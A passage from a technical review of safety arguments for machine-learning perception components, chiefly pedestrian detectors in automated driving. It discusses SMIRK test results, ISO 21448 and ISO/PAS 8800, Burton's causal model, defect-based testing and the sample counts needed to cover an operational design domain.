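The paper shows its reasoning, so a reader can check it, and some steps do not hold up. One requirement on the component allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection. From this, the paper derives that at most 79.8% of frames may lack one. The figure appears to treat frames as independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the failure limit used elsewhere in the derivation. On a real road, worn paint that hides a marking in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so runs of 94 frames without a detection would be far more common than the calculation allows.

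Shahbeigi and colleagues model persistent errors by assuming that the probability of failure grows by 5% with each frame. They conclude that it must start below 0.027 for the risk over 143 frames to be acceptable. Multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before, reproduces this figure, but the supposed probabilities exceed 1 from about the 76th frame. The final requirement, an accuracy of 0.889, permits errors in 11.1% of frames, four times the derived limit. They call this accuracy a practical lower bound that accounts for safeguards elsewhere in the system.

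The limit on position error is looser than intended. It applies to the average squared error, which is measured in square metres, so a value of 0.66 permits a typical error of about 0.81 m rather than 0.66 m. Averaging would also allow a few very large errors among many small ones.

For robustness, Shahbeigi and colleagues attach each set of performance requirements to parts of the ODD, such as highway driving in sun and highway driving in rain, and add parts until they cover the whole ODD. "Robust to weather" then means meeting the same measurable limits in each kind of weather. They also recognise that none of these probabilities captures certain failures. If the model always fails on a certain input, the failure can last until someone intervenes, so developers have to find and remove such blind spots before release.

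### Two arguments for pedestrian detection

Test results are available for two similar arguments. Gauerhof and colleagues consider a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in the UK, in daylight and variable weather. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The paper takes most of its requirements from the crossing argument, so the two can be compared directly. The SMIRK results here are for the verification data, with SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar inputs switched on.

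| Requirement | Crossing argument | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Find pedestrians | At 50 m, with no permitted miss rate; log-average miss rate 29.03% | At least 93% within 80 m: 94.4%. At most 7% missed within 50 m: 3.2% |
| Limit misses in a sequence | At most one in five frames: no test | At most one in five frames, in 99% of sequences: 97.7% |
| Locate them within 50 cm | No result | Largest error 12.8 cm |
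| Avoid false detections | No requirement | At most 0.1% of images: 0.015% |
| Run fast enough | No requirement | 10 images a second: slowest image took 0.052 seconds |
| Perform in all situations in the ODD | Impossible to assess with the data | Claimed from results for eight subgroups of the images |
| Cope with component failures | No test | No requirement |

For the crossing argument, Gauerhof and colleagues trained their network on JAAD, a public dataset of real video recorded in North America and Eastern Europe, in which 25 videos show designated or signalised crossings. The paper does not give the size of a separate test set. The log-average miss rate is the share of missed pedestrians, averaged over settings that permit more or fewer false detections. It rose to 46.78% for people between 50 and 75 pixels tall in the image, and to 62.18% for people of that height who were more than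 three-quarters hidden. A car that missed nearly a third of pedestrians would not be safe, but none of these results formally fails the requirement, because it sets no numerical target.

Gauerhof and colleagues also checked the data against 14 requirements and found that it clearly met only those on camera format and position. The videos contained no UK crossings, no fog and nobody running, and most of the people were much closer than 50 m. The dataset also lacked people with disabilities and adequate variety in skin colour. Even the result for camera format is doubtful, because Gauerhof and colleagues later note that the recordings came from consumer cameras, not the sensors usual in automated vehicles. They conclude that the dataset is insufficient for the safety argument. The requirements were useful mainly for showing which data would have to be collected.

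SMIRK has far more test data, all of it simulated. The verification set contains 208,884 images, of which 202,712 show a pedestrian. These come from 1,848 scripted scenarios that share only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Borg and colleagues trained the network on three other figures. The ODD is a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

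"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" concludes that SMIRK meets all of its requirements, but the results do not quite support this. Without its filter for unfamiliar objects, SMIRK produced false detections in 0.21% of images within 80 m, more than twice the permitted rate. The filter, which rejects detected objects that differ too much from the training data, reduced the rate to 0.015%. However, it also rejected real people, increasing the number of images with missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972.

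The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain two or more misses, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured share is 2.3% with the filter and 0.13% without it. On the verification data, SMIRK fails to meet its written target for sequences when the filter is on, and its target for false detections when the filter is off.

One figure, the construction worker, accounts for 92% of the additional misses. The filter raised the number of missed images of the worker from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. All of the additional misses occurred within 50 m of the car. A plausible cause is that nobody in the training data wore clothes like the worker's. The share of missed images could also understate the consequences, because SMIRK continues to treat an object as unfamiliar after rejecting it once. SMIRK still meets the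 overall requirements because they average over the three figures and allow 7% of pedestrians to be missed.

SMIRK did even worse with people at the edge of the image, whom Borg and colleagues count as partly hidden. With the filter on, it missed them in 226 of 1,031 images, or 22%. It would fail the 7% limit if that limit applied to this group separately.

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system. From 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, they selected 25 scenarios so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. The car started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a woman ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit her at almost the full 16 m/s. These collisions don't violate the top requirement, which is to start braking when a collision is imminent. In 13 more scenarios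 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes, the car correctly did not brake.

The 93% target first appeared in the AMLAS guidance as an example of how to write a requirement. Borg and colleagues adopted it after checking that it was feasible and worked in system tests, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. Their calculation is stricter than necessary because they divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian. SMIRK's detection rate within 80 m is about 98% when only images with a pedestrian are counted.

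SMIRK's evidence fits its stated context much better than the JAAD videos fit UK roads, largely because Borg and colleagues defined the context from the simulator's catalogue of objects. The only pedestrians are the eight figures in that catalogue, and only scripted objects appear on the road. Borg and colleagues intend SMIRK only for simulators and have not systematically analysed how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle. Transferring it would require replacing most of the data and repeating the tests.

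### The semantic gap

A more basic objection to these arguments is that engineers might not need a learned component if they could write a complete specification of what counts as a pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements that developers use to build and test it. They add that even a credible set of concrete requirements is very hard to formalise in an open environment.

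Hawkins and colleagues note that leaving the requirements to the data is a particular problem for rare events such as accidents. A dataset may contain few examples of the situations that lead to accidents, and the requirements for those situations are then missing from both the document and the data.

The usual reply is that a safety argument doesn't need a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki argued in 2019 for partial specifications of ML components, which cover only the properties that matter for safety. Shahbeigi and colleagues present their work as a complement to that idea. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph. A developer could therefore require that the component almost never report a higher limit than the sign shows, without describing what a speed sign looks like. SMIRK contains a similar rule, which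 rejects detections that place a pedestrian in the air.

The pedestrian cases partly support this reply. Developers could require a position within 50 cm, or at most one miss in five frames, without defining a pedestrian in pixels. But testers can check those requirements only against labels, and on a real street an annotator has to decide whether a person on a scooter or a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian. SMIRK avoids this problem because the simulator supplies the labels, but its simulated pedestrians lack the variety of real people.

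A precise requirement may also differ from what people want. Borg and colleagues count a detection as false if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box is less than half of the area the two boxes cover together. After filtering, 533 false detections remained over all distances, 512 of them from images of the child. Most were more than 80 m away, where a child occupies only a few pixels and a small error in the box brings the overlap below the threshold. The detector had found a real child, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that braking for a child on a collision course would have been correct. A developer who suppressed uncertain detections to reduce this error count could improve the score while making the car more dangerous.

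## Arguments from known insufficiencies

An argument from known insufficiencies addresses weaknesses that can cause an accident even when nothing in the system is broken. For example, a pedestrian detector with a working camera and software that runs as written can cause a crash by missing a man lying in the road, because everyone in its training images was standing or walking.

### From insufficiency to hazardous behaviour

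Authors usually take this approach from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022). ISO's earlier series on electrical and electronic faults in cars, ISO 26262, assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption is false. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The standard is meant for functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to detect and interpret a vehicle's surroundings, and ISO notes that the problem particularly concerns those that use machine learning.

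A functional insufficiency can stay hidden for years. It causes harm only when a triggering condition, such as fog or an oddly shaped vehicle, makes the component produce a wrong output and the vehicle then behaves dangerously. Engineers have to look beyond the component for these conditions. For example, the optical properties of the windscreen can affect a camera, and foreseeable misuse by the driver also counts as a triggering condition.

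ISO distinguishes insufficiencies of specification from performance insufficiencies. If a pedestrian detector is required to detect only upright people and misses a man lying in the road, it has met its requirement, and the specification is insufficient. If the requirement covers people lying down and the detector still misses him, its performance is insufficient. The difference matters because engineers derive many of their tests from requirements. Such tests can expose a performance insufficiency, but they will not include people lying down if the requirement omits them. To find that omission, someone has to compare the requirement with actual street conditions.

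For a learned component the line is less clear, because the training data act as part of the specification. Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* therefore treats gaps in the datasets as a form of specification insufficiency. On that view, if the training set contains no people on the ground, they are missing from the specification even if a written requirement mentions them.

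ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They change the design or restrict the function to make known hazardous scenarios safe, and they search for unknown ones to treat the same way. The two areas need different evidence because engineers can build a known triggering condition into a test, but can only estimate the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of, for instance through long-term driving tests.

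Gauerhof (2024) points out in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains how to ensure the safety of a learned function. In December 2024, ISO published guidance on this in *Road vehicles* (2024), a "publicly available specification" numbered ISO/PAS 8800, which extends both older standards to AI systems in vehicles. For functional insufficiencies, it adds a model of how errors arise in an AI system, which engineers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. It also covers the safety analysis of datasets, the categories of evidence in an assurance argument, and how to re-evaluate that argument while the vehicle is in use. It applies to some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

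ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how much testing is enough. ISO explains that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the product or the process. Each project must therefore build its own argument and decide, for example, how many test images of fog to collect. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

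### Burton's causal model

While ISO/PAS 8800 was still in preparation, Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, proposed that new standards for AI refer to a causal model of safety. His own model adapts a general theory of dependability, in which a fault leads to an error inside a system and the error leads to a failure. For a learned component, the chain has five links:

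1. A cause lies in the training data, the model's architecture or the engineers' limited knowledge. Burton's examples are distributional shift, a lack of scalable oversight (people cannot check enough of what the model does) and ontological uncertainty (engineers do not know everything that the inputs may contain).
2. The cause produces an insufficiency in the trained model, such as a failure to generalise to unfamiliar images.
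3. A triggering input exposes the insufficiency.
4. The model produces an error, for example by missing a pedestrian.
5. Later processing steps do not catch the error, and the system fails by doing something unsafe.

Engineers can break the chain in several places. Better training data may remove a cause, while a comparison with radar may stop an error from becoming a failure. Burton sorts the evidence for such measures into four categories, shown here with examples for the pedestrian detector:

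| Category of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | The share of pedestrians missed in a representative test |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies in the model | Whether misses come singly or in long runs, and how small a change to an image causes one |
| Operation-time measures | The share of the detector's misses that a comparison with radar catches |
| Design-time measures | A more balanced training set, followed by a repeat of the tests above |

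Burton expects no category to be enough without the others. Engineers can extend a failure rate measured on test inputs to other inputs with more confidence if they know what causes the errors and how they are distributed. Operation-time measures affect how many errors the model may make. If a later step filters out most false alarms, designers can tune the detector to miss fewer pedestrians, even if it raises more false alarms. Missed pedestrians are harder to correct, because the later step would have to find someone the detector did not report. Any design change requires new measurements, and engineers repeat the cycle until the argument is convincing. If it never is, they have to narrow the conditions in which the system operates or expect less of it.

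In simplified form, Burton's complete argument is

for every relevant property: (measured value ≥ target) and (share of errors caught ≥ required share) ⇒ probability of keeping the guarantees ≥ acceptance criterion

Burton calls the inference marked by the arrow a "leap of faith". He and his colleagues had earlier postulated a similar step from a measure on a sample to performance in use. The additional premises should make the leap smaller, but nobody can calculate the targets from the acceptance criterion alone. To set a target for robustness, engineers must know how strongly robustness is related to dangerous failures, and Burton writes that they still need to investigate such correlations empirically. He attributes slow progress in the field partly to safety researchers describing how to structure arguments without detailed criteria for the evidence, while ML researchers have improved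 individual metrics without showing that the improvements make a system acceptably safe.

Burton's example, an analysis of a pedestrian detector, contains no measurements. In two of its six rows, the insufficiency is a lack of generalisation, the design-time measure is a balanced training set, and the metric is how much of the ODD the data cover. That metric describes only the images, so a safety argument would also need miss rates for the newly covered conditions.

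### One chain for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the car drives west on a winter afternoon with the sun just above the street. The light saturates part of the camera image, which means that the pixels there reach their maximum value and lose all detail. A woman crosses the road within the bright patch, and the detector misses her. There are two performance insufficiencies here, the camera's limited range of brightness and the detector's inability to find people in washed-out images. Each link needs its own test:

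| Link | Test |
|---|---|
| The training set contains few images taken towards a low sun | Count the images by the sun's height and its angle to the camera |
| The car meets low sun with pedestrians ahead | Calculate the sun's position along the city's streets and combine it with cloud records and pedestrian counts |
| Low sun saturates the image | Record with the production camera behind the production windscreen, and measure the saturated area at several sun angles |
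| The detector misses people in saturated images | Film the same people in the same places with and without low sun, and compare the miss rates |
| The radar does not catch the miss | Replay the misses with the radar data recorded at the same moment |
| The car does not stop in time | Drive towards a moving dummy on a test track with the sun ahead |

Comparing miss rates with and without low sun also shows whether the entry belongs on the list. If the rates are the same, the detector has some other problem, and more images of low sun will not solve it.

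With results for the middle four links, engineers can estimate how much this chain adds to the overall failure rate. In an invented example, 1% of pedestrian encounters happen with low sun ahead, half of these produce a saturated image around the person, the detector misses 20% of the people in such images, and the radar catches 90% of the misses. The probability that both sensors miss a pedestrian in this way is then

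0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand encounters. If the target for the detector and radar together is one in a thousand, low sun uses up a tenth of it.

Each figure must come from the cases that remain after the previous link. The radar may find 90% of all pedestrians but only half of those the detector misses, perhaps because small and distant people are hard for both to detect. The result would be five in ten thousand, or half the target. A data sheet that gives the radar's general detection rate cannot rule this out.

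### Defect-based testing

The chain for low sun begins with a weakness that somebody already suspects. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a way to search for test data that expose further weaknesses. They borrow the idea from software testing, where engineers define classes of defect, such as division by zero, and write tests likely to reveal them. Their process for ML components has four steps:

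1. Choose a metric or method for assessing test data, and identify the class of defect that it addresses.
2. Apply it to the test set. If the set does not reach the target value, add new data.
3. Measure the component's performance on the new data. If performance falls, the new data are effective tests.
4. If further classes of defect matter, choose another metric or method and repeat.

Sahu and Carlan tried the process on two components. One recognises stop signs and uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a dataset with 43 classes of sign. They measured the component's false negative rate, the share of stop signs it misses. The other marks railway tracks in RailSem19, a collection of 8,500 images taken from trains and trams. They trained it on 4,200 images and tested it on 1,000, using mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class of object, this measure divides the area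 shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover, then averages the results over the classes.

Collecting new images would have been laborious, so Sahu and Carlan altered existing ones. The results in the last column are for the altered images alone:

| Component | Alteration | Measure | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Artificial snow | False negative rate | 3.33% | 32.6% |
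| Stop signs | Changes that produce patterns of neuron activity missing from the test set | False negative rate | 3.33% | 98.33% |
| Stop signs | Noise designed to make other images pass for stop signs | False positive rate | Not reported | 25.82% |
| Railway tracks | Artificial fog | mIoU | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Railway tracks | Random noise, as from a poor sensor | mIoU | 57.89% | Under 5% |

Sahu and Carlan count these results as a success because the tests are meant to find inputs on which the component fails, though the same results would weaken an argument from measured performance. The tests suggest that snow might increase the share of overlooked stop signs tenfold, which the original test set did not reveal. Developers can respond by collecting images of real snow, retraining the component or keeping the car off snowy roads.

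A fall in performance shows a relevant weakness only if the component could meet images like the altered ones. Snow thick enough to hide a sign from a human driver would also raise the false negative rate, and Sahu and Carlan report no check of whether people could still read the signs. The 98.33% result is the hardest to interpret, because the alterations were designed to produce unusual activity inside the network, not to represent road conditions. Sahu and Carlan accept that engineers should check whether artificial attacks can occur within the ODD, and that using synthetic test data needs more research. They did not compare their process with adding randomly chosen images, so the experiments cannot show how much the systematic search contributed.

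After a runtime monitor was added to reject unfamiliar images, the false negative rate on the remaining snowy images was 7.9%. The paper does not state how many images the monitor rejected. A car that rejects an image of a stop sign has still not recognised the sign, so the improvement depends on what the car does after a rejection.

A test set built in this way cannot also provide the failure rate in use, because the result depends on how many images of each kind the testers include. At the measured rates, the component would overlook 18% of the stop signs in a set of 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 snowy ones, but 6% if the set had only 100 snowy images. If one sign in fifty is snowy in use, and real snow has the same effect as artificial snow, the actual rate is 3.9%.

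Weighting by the operational profile can correct the proportions only if the snowy images are a fair sample of snowy conditions. The third step can bias that sample if it is used as a filter, as Sahu and Carlan suggest, with a minimum threshold that new data must meet. The remaining snowy images would then be harder than snowy images in general, and knowing how often it snows would not correct the error. Burton wants test inputs to be both representative and able to reveal failures. Keeping two datasets, with one sampled according to the operational profile and left unfiltered, can satisfy both demands.

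### The completeness objection

The railway test set included 712 of the 714 possible pairs of scene labels that Sahu and Carlan had chosen. This form of coverage measurement (k-projection coverage) made the set look almost complete, yet it contained no fog, because fog was not among the labels. The same problem affects any argument built on a list:

1. The author concludes that the component is acceptably safe because designers have removed or contained every insufficiency on the list. This follows only if the insufficiencies missing from the list add little risk.
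2. Engineers derive their targeted tests from the list, so these tests are designed to find or measure the insufficiencies on it.
3. An unlisted insufficiency therefore has no test of its own. Good results in all the targeted tests are not evidence that it is absent or harmless.

Tests that target one weakness sometimes reveal another by accident, as when SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar objects turned out to reject the construction worker. But a safety argument can't rely on such accidents, and they don't show how many other weaknesses remain.

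GSN diagrams can hide the difficulty. Burton and Herd's model argument puts the list of potential causes of insufficiencies in a context node. The strategy beneath it addresses each listed cause, and every branch can end in sound evidence even though nothing supports the list itself. An author could fix this by adding a goal such as "unlisted causes contribute less than a tenth of the permitted failure rate", which would need its own evidence.

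Vague entries can also make a list complete. "Lack of generalisation" appears in three of the six rows of Burton's analysis, and it would cover freezing drizzle, people lying in the road and almost anything else the detector has not learned. But no engineer could derive a test for freezing drizzle from that phrase. To make the entries testable, someone has to name particular conditions, and they may then leave some out.

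One reply is to keep searching with different methods. Burton combines an analysis that starts from possible insufficiencies with one that works backwards from failures found in testing. Sahu and Carlan describe a method by Zendel and colleagues that pairs physical quantities with guide words. Pairing "light source intensity" with "more", for example, leads to overexposed objects, so the method would have put low sun on the list before anyone saw it cause a miss. Such searches can find many omissions, but they give no rule for when to stop. A search that finds nothing new is weak evidence of completeness if it uses the same vocabulary as earlier searches. Zendel's method would find ice on the glass only if its quantities included the state of the glass.

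Another reply is that use will reveal what the search missed. ISO added a clause on the operation phase to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. Burton and Herd propose that when a newly discovered condition undermines a system's safety argument, the system should be restricted or withdrawn until engineers can build a new argument. This lets engineers correct the argument, but it provides no evidence at release. Somebody also has to notice the failure. If the detector misses a pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement in time, there is no collision, and the detector's output contains no record of the pedestrian. Other failures are noticed only because someone dies, as in a crash Gauerhof recounts in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, misclassified a crossing truck with a white tarpaulin.

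The remaining reply is to estimate the risk from unlisted insufficiencies without identifying them. In a test drive through representative conditions, every failure counts, whether or not its cause is on the list, so the zero-failure bound of 3/n covers unknown causes too. When failures do occur, engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method that puts the probability that the next failure has a new cause at roughly the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the number of failures. If engineers trace 200 misses to their triggering conditions and six conditions appear only once, the next miss has about a 3% chance of involving a new condition.

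Both calculations rest on the same premises as arguments from measured performance, and those premises are hardest to satisfy for rare conditions. A test fleet that drives only from April to October can produce a low estimate for unknown causes without encountering freezing drizzle. The Good–Turing estimate also gives all failures equal weight, so a 3% chance of a new cause could mean another source of false alarms or a condition in which the detector misses everyone.

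## Turning a named context into a set of tests

Suppose the ODD for the pedestrian detector includes the words "rain, night, urban". Before the makers can set a test result beside those words, they have to do four things:

1. Choose attributes, such as rainfall and light, and divide each into values with measurable limits. Rainfall might have three values: none, up to 2.5 mm an hour, and more than that.
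2. Label every test image with its value for each attribute.
3. Count the images in each situation (each combination of values) and collect more for the situations that have too few.
4. Measure the miss rate in each situation and calculate how uncertain it is.

Mistakes in the early steps limit the later steps. If nobody chooses "ice on the glass" as an attribute, the labels will not record it, and counting them cannot reveal that images of it are missing.

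### What engineers report

Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, asked 13 people how the car industry defines operational contexts. Seven worked for two suppliers of automotive systems and four for three car makers. The other two came from a Japanese research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. Four of the 13 later voted on the problems that had come up, and the paper lists the ones that won a majority.

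One of these problems is that engineers have no agreed way to describe non-numerical conditions, so it is unclear what "good weather conditions" means, and one team's context description is hard to compare with another's. There is also no accepted method for showing that an ODD is complete. Companies also differ on where to start. One interviewee described deriving the ODD from the use case, which describes what the function should do, while another described starting with an ODD and adjusting it and the use cases until they were consistent.

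Interviewees also said that engineers often fail to document assumptions about the context as assumptions, so the people who develop a function cannot tell them apart from facts. A typical example is the assumption that some measured quantity changes linearly. A GSN diagram cannot show this problem. Reviewers can question an assumption that the diagram records in an oval, but if nobody wrote the assumption down, reviewers don't know to question it and testers don't know to test it.

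For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies. One participant said that engineers can select more samples from parts of the ODD where the model does badly, such as night or snow. But some of the data needed to cover an ODD are hard to get. The same participant gave the example of animals, since someone has to search the recordings for the few frames that contain one. Engineers also have trouble safely collecting enough data on rare, dangerous cases even to build a realistic simulation.

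Another participant asked how to define coverage for children. Engineers could divide images of children by the child's size in the image or by the surroundings, but they would still have to decide whether the children were varied enough. A third participant suspected that annotators mark people less accurately on rainy nights than by day. If so, label errors are more common in the situations where the detector also performs worst, and an error rate averaged over the whole dataset understates the rate in those situations.

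Both studies record what a few dozen people in one industry said, and Heyn and colleagues conducted most of their interviews at a single supplier. The studies show that these problems occur, but not how often.

### How many samples the situations need

Suppose the makers choose ten attributes with four values each. The number of situations is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

If a system has no misses in 299 independent samples, the zero-failure bound supports a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The makers would need 299 such samples for each situation, or about 314 million in total. A limit of one in a thousand would take about ten times as many.

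The 95% confidence level applies to each situation separately. If a thousand situations each had a true miss rate of exactly 1%, about 50 of them would still show no misses in 299 samples. Rare situations also take the longest to sample from ordinary driving. If one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 belongs to a situation, a test fleet needs about three million encounters to collect 299 examples of it.

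*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for tests that cover all essential scenarios in the original design, as in conventional testing, because nobody can enumerate every driving situation. Somebody then has to decide which scenarios are essential. One way to avoid deciding case by case is to set a weaker requirement than full coverage of every situation.

### Covering pairs instead of situations

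Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, define such a requirement, called k-projection coverage. An engineer picks a small number k, goes through every choice of k attributes, and calculates

coverage = combinations of k values that appear in the data / combinations of k values that can occur

The data only have to include each value once when k = 1, but they have to include every combination of values when k equals the number of attributes. Cheng and colleagues also let experts give each value a weight. The number of samples a combination needs is the product of its values' weights, and extra samples do not count.

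For k = 2, ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations. Each image contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all.

The saving has a price, which is visible with only three attributes:

| Image | Weather | Light | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Rural |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Urban |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Urban |
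| 4 | Rain | Night | Rural |

These four images contain all 12 value pairs, so pairwise coverage is 100%. Yet none shows rain at night in a city, the context the makers named. Collecting 299 images of each of these four kinds would still not produce an image of that context.

Pairwise coverage is enough only if one or two conditions together can bring out every important failure. The low-sun failure already needs three: the sun must be low, the sky clear and the car facing the light. Covering triples would catch it, at the cost of 7,680 combinations for ten attributes with four values. (For 20 attributes with three values, Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 triples, but their own definition gives 30,780. Full coverage would mean almost 3.5 billion situations.)

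Cheng and colleagues give a driving example with six attributes: weather, the shape of the lane, the number of lanes, the lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. These attributes give 96 combinations of values, but only 72 are possible because, for example, a car cannot be in the second lane of a one-lane road. Cheng and colleagues began with five images and used a simulator to produce six more, each time choosing the combination that raised coverage most. The 11 images cover every possible pair of attribute values but at most 11 of the 72 possible combinations. Cheng and colleagues report no detector results on these images. *ComOpT* (2021) later used the same kind of coverage to generate test scenarios for driving systems.

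### Full coverage in a small aviation example

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole ODD, not just pairs within it, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that data are complete if they span the combinations in the ODD and representative if they follow its distribution. It adds that most existing work addresses only completeness.

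*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure completeness for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Its ODD has only five variables: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into bins produces 55,296,000 combinations.

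The researchers first reduced this number to 192,000 combinations by holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and merging the nine possible values of the previous advice. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in height to meet in the time left, or are already moving apart, which left 76,416.

They compared these combinations with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier work:

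| | All combinations | After removing non-critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| With at least one row of data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

The covered combinations average about 305 rows each, and the rest have none. An even spread would have put about ten rows in each of the 192,000 combinations. The earlier tests had not been designed for coverage, and the method lists the missing combinations so that engineers can turn them into new scenarios. This is realistic with a simulator, since even 299 samples for each of the 76,416 combinations would total about 23 million.

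Stefani and colleagues write that the reductions preserve every safety-relevant combination. But the system's advice depends partly on its previous advice, and after the merger a combination counts as covered even if the tests include only one of the nine values for previous advice. Encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart are harmless only as long as the advice is sensible. If a pilot is below the other aircraft and descending, a faulty network could tell them to climb towards it, and the reduced list would not require a test for that.

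Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once one data point falls in it. They stress that coverage shows only that someone ran the system under that combination, not that it behaved correctly. A report of 100% coverage would therefore complete the third of the four steps but not the fourth.

### Data categories in an aviation ODD

Counting combinations treats all data inside the ODD alike. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts data by their relation to the ODD's limits and to errors in its definition. Its example is a model used during take-off, whose ODD has two parameters, altitude (sea level to 15,000 ft) and speed (Mach 0 to Mach 0.4).

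| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Parameters are at their limits together, within the intended use | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Parameters are at their limits together, outside the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
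| Outlier | Outside the ODD | A heavy cargo aircraft taking off at Mach 0.5 |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD, but only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in warmer air than the training data came from |

Several of these categories lead directly to tests. Random sampling rarely produces a value exactly at a limit, so engineers have to create edge cases and feasible corner cases deliberately. They can drop infeasible corner cases from the required tests. An outlier may show that the ODD is wrong. For example, if cargo aircraft are meant to use the system, the speed limit has to rise to Mach 0.5, and engineers need data from the new region.

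A data point's category also depends on which part of the system an engineer is considering. The component containing the take-off model is meant to work down to 1,300 ft below sea level, but in the example there are too few data from such low airports to train on, so the engineers restrict the model to sea level and above. An aircraft at sea level is then an edge case for the model but nominal for the component. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) similarly points out that the limits of a system's ODD do not always match the limits in the data that matter to its ML parts.

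Novelties are the hardest to test for. Freezing drizzle is a novelty for the pedestrian detector because it counts as rain but the makers' table has no column for ice. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring during operation may not detect novelties either. If engineers could measure the relevant feature, they would presumably have made it a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues mainly recommend identifying the parameters more thoroughly during development. They also noted in 2023 that aviation standards did not yet include a process for verifying ODD coverage.

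### Estimating performance in each situation

Once the data are sorted into situations, engineers can measure the component in each one. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp keep a separate subjective opinion for every situation, so the uncertainty shrinks only where cases accumulate. With r successes, s failures and a prior of a, the estimated success rate in a situation is

estimate = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

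The overall estimate weights these by how often each situation occurs, like the earlier calculation for rain and dry weather.

The method can also account for uncertainty about the situation. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining when the detector missed someone, the miss adds 0.8 to the tally for rain and 0.2 to the tally for dry weather.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates settled on the true values over 5,000 cycles. This checks only the mathematics, because the simulation always supplied the correct situation and kept each failure rate constant. Herd, Kelly and Trapp then tested a real object detector, YOLOv12, on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a collection of labelled driving scenes. Each labelled person was one trial. The table shows their results with a prior of 0.5. It adds an ordinary 95% binomial interval, which uses no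 prior and treats the cases as independent, and a last row for a situation without data.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty | Binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, all data pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Persons, clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Persons, rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 | 0.53–0.63 |
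| Persons, fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.08–0.45 |
| Trucks, foggy night | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0–0.98 |
| Any situation without data | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | None |

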